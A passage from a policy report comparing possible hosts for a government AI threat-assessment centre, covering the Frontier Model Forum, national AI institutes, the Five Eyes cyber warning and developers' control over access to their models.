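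**The Energy Department** has weapons scientists, supercomputers and laboratories accustomed to secret work, which would suit a centre that began with biological and nuclear threats. It knows less about who is trying to misuse the models, so it would depend on the intelligence agencies for that information. According to Transformer, it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which gives it a reason to protect its relationship with them.

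**A separate body** could have all of Hersman's conditions written into its statute. But it would take the longest to set up, and she warned against waiting for solutions that require new legal powers and long negotiations.

Hersman's centre would need the intelligence agencies' networks, buildings and legal powers, which favours housing it in the Director's office. The ban on punitive use would also be more credible there than at Commerce, because the office does not regulate companies. Energy would be a sensible alternative if the centre only ever covered weapons science, but she designed it to expand.

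### An association of the companies themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts to attack or manipulate the models, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm.

The companies have the evidence and the engineers who understand it. If OpenAI finds a trick that defeats its safeguards, it can warn Google the same day without waiting for security clearances. Each member also has a self-interested reason to help its rivals, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict regulation of them all. A minister cannot dismiss the Forum's head or suppress its work.

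But the companies the Forum would assess also fund it. If six members paid equal shares, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one left in anger. This matters little when the Forum is assessing an outside attacker, since every member benefits from an honest warning. It matters much more if the Forum has to judge that one member's model is more dangerous than the others', or that all members should delay a release.

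The Forum is therefore better suited to exchanging alerts than to producing assessments on which governments rely. It also cannot speak for developers that have not joined, and it has no right to see government secrets. Hersman also noted that competition authorities may object when the leading companies in a market pool information. Her centre would reduce this problem by combining anonymised data itself, so the companies would not have to pass it to each other.

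The public record does not show whether the members' money has influenced the Forum's work. The Forum's most sensitive exchanges are confidential, and the members share an interest in keeping them that way.

### Working across borders without a joint centre

National AI institutes began forming a network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each institute remains part of its own government, keeps its own staff and makes its own agreements with companies. Members have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results differ, which can reveal a badly designed test. The network cannot obtain a model that a company or government refuses to share. AISI and CAISI have a separate agreement to share research and testing, but it did not prevent the interruption of September 2026.

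Hersman thought a fully joint international centre would be "too complex and slow to negotiate". She preferred a network that could later include the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Export controls would limit what the United States could share even with these allies.

The International AI Safety Report relies mainly on published research, so no company can stop the work by cutting off access to a model, and readers can check the sources. But the writers cannot test an unreleased model or find out what the intelligence agencies know about its likely users. Britain commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Almost 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025. Thirty countries and several international organisations nominated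 advisers, and AISI supplied the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

AISI's role gives the British government some influence over the report's staff and timetable. But Bengio and the writers would be well placed to object if a minister tried to change a conclusion, since they have reputations and jobs outside the government. In this respect, the report's independence depends more on its authors than on which institution houses its secretariat.

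#### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI models would soon be capable of overwhelming the cyber defences of governments and businesses. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* quotes their warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies urged organisations to fix faulty software, replace old systems and limit access to the most important ones.

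The five governments did this without a joint centre or a common host. Any of them could have refused to sign, so no single agency could impose its view. Their cyber security agencies had issued joint public advisories before, including one in April 2022 on Russian attacks, but a joint forecast about AI was unusual. A former intelligence officer wrote in The Cipher Brief that he could not recall an earlier joint public warning by the partners, despite those advisories, and thought their unanimity was a message in itself.

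The five agencies' signatures are weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be, because the agencies exchange intelligence every day and depend on the same few American companies for knowledge of the most capable models. If those companies' tests overstated the danger, all five agencies could have made the same mistake.

Later events fit the forecast. Burnham told MPs in November that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. But a one-off forecast leaves nobody responsible for updating it. A standing centre would have to revisit its forecast, explain what it had got wrong and tell hospitals and banks whether the danger was still growing.

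### Evidence that belongs to companies

Most of a terrorism centre's information comes from other parts of the state, and a president or a law can require them to share it. In frontier AI, companies hold the models, the records of how people use them and most of the test results. Companies can usually withdraw access to these without breaking any law, and a foreign government can ask them to do so.

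The companies are also the subject of the assessment and, unlike terrorist groups, can choose what to show the analysts. A developer can decide which version of a model to submit, how long testers get and whether they may switch off its safeguards. If a tester publishes a harsh report, the developer may delay their access to the next model. Any host, even one independent of ministers, therefore has a reason to keep developers happy.

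Analysts can check a test result by having a second team repeat the test on the same AI model, whereas an informant's report may be impossible to check. Two institutes that disagree can compare their methods and run the test again, as long as both still have access to the model. Their conclusions go out of date quickly, however, because a company may release several new versions within a year.

A government could give its testers a legal right to examine models, though this would work best in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. It could also ask companies for a copy of each model, which they could not then withdraw, but every extra copy would increase the risk of theft by spies. Even with both measures, testers would need the intelligence agencies, as a terrorism centre does, to find out who intends to misuse a model.

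A simpler protection would be for each institute to publish a list of the important models it has been unable to test. Readers would then know when a reassuring report left out the newest model, and companies would have to explain a refusal. AISI did something like this when it disclosed that it had no access to Mythos 5.1, but such disclosures are exceptions because the British government refuses to comment on which models it tests.
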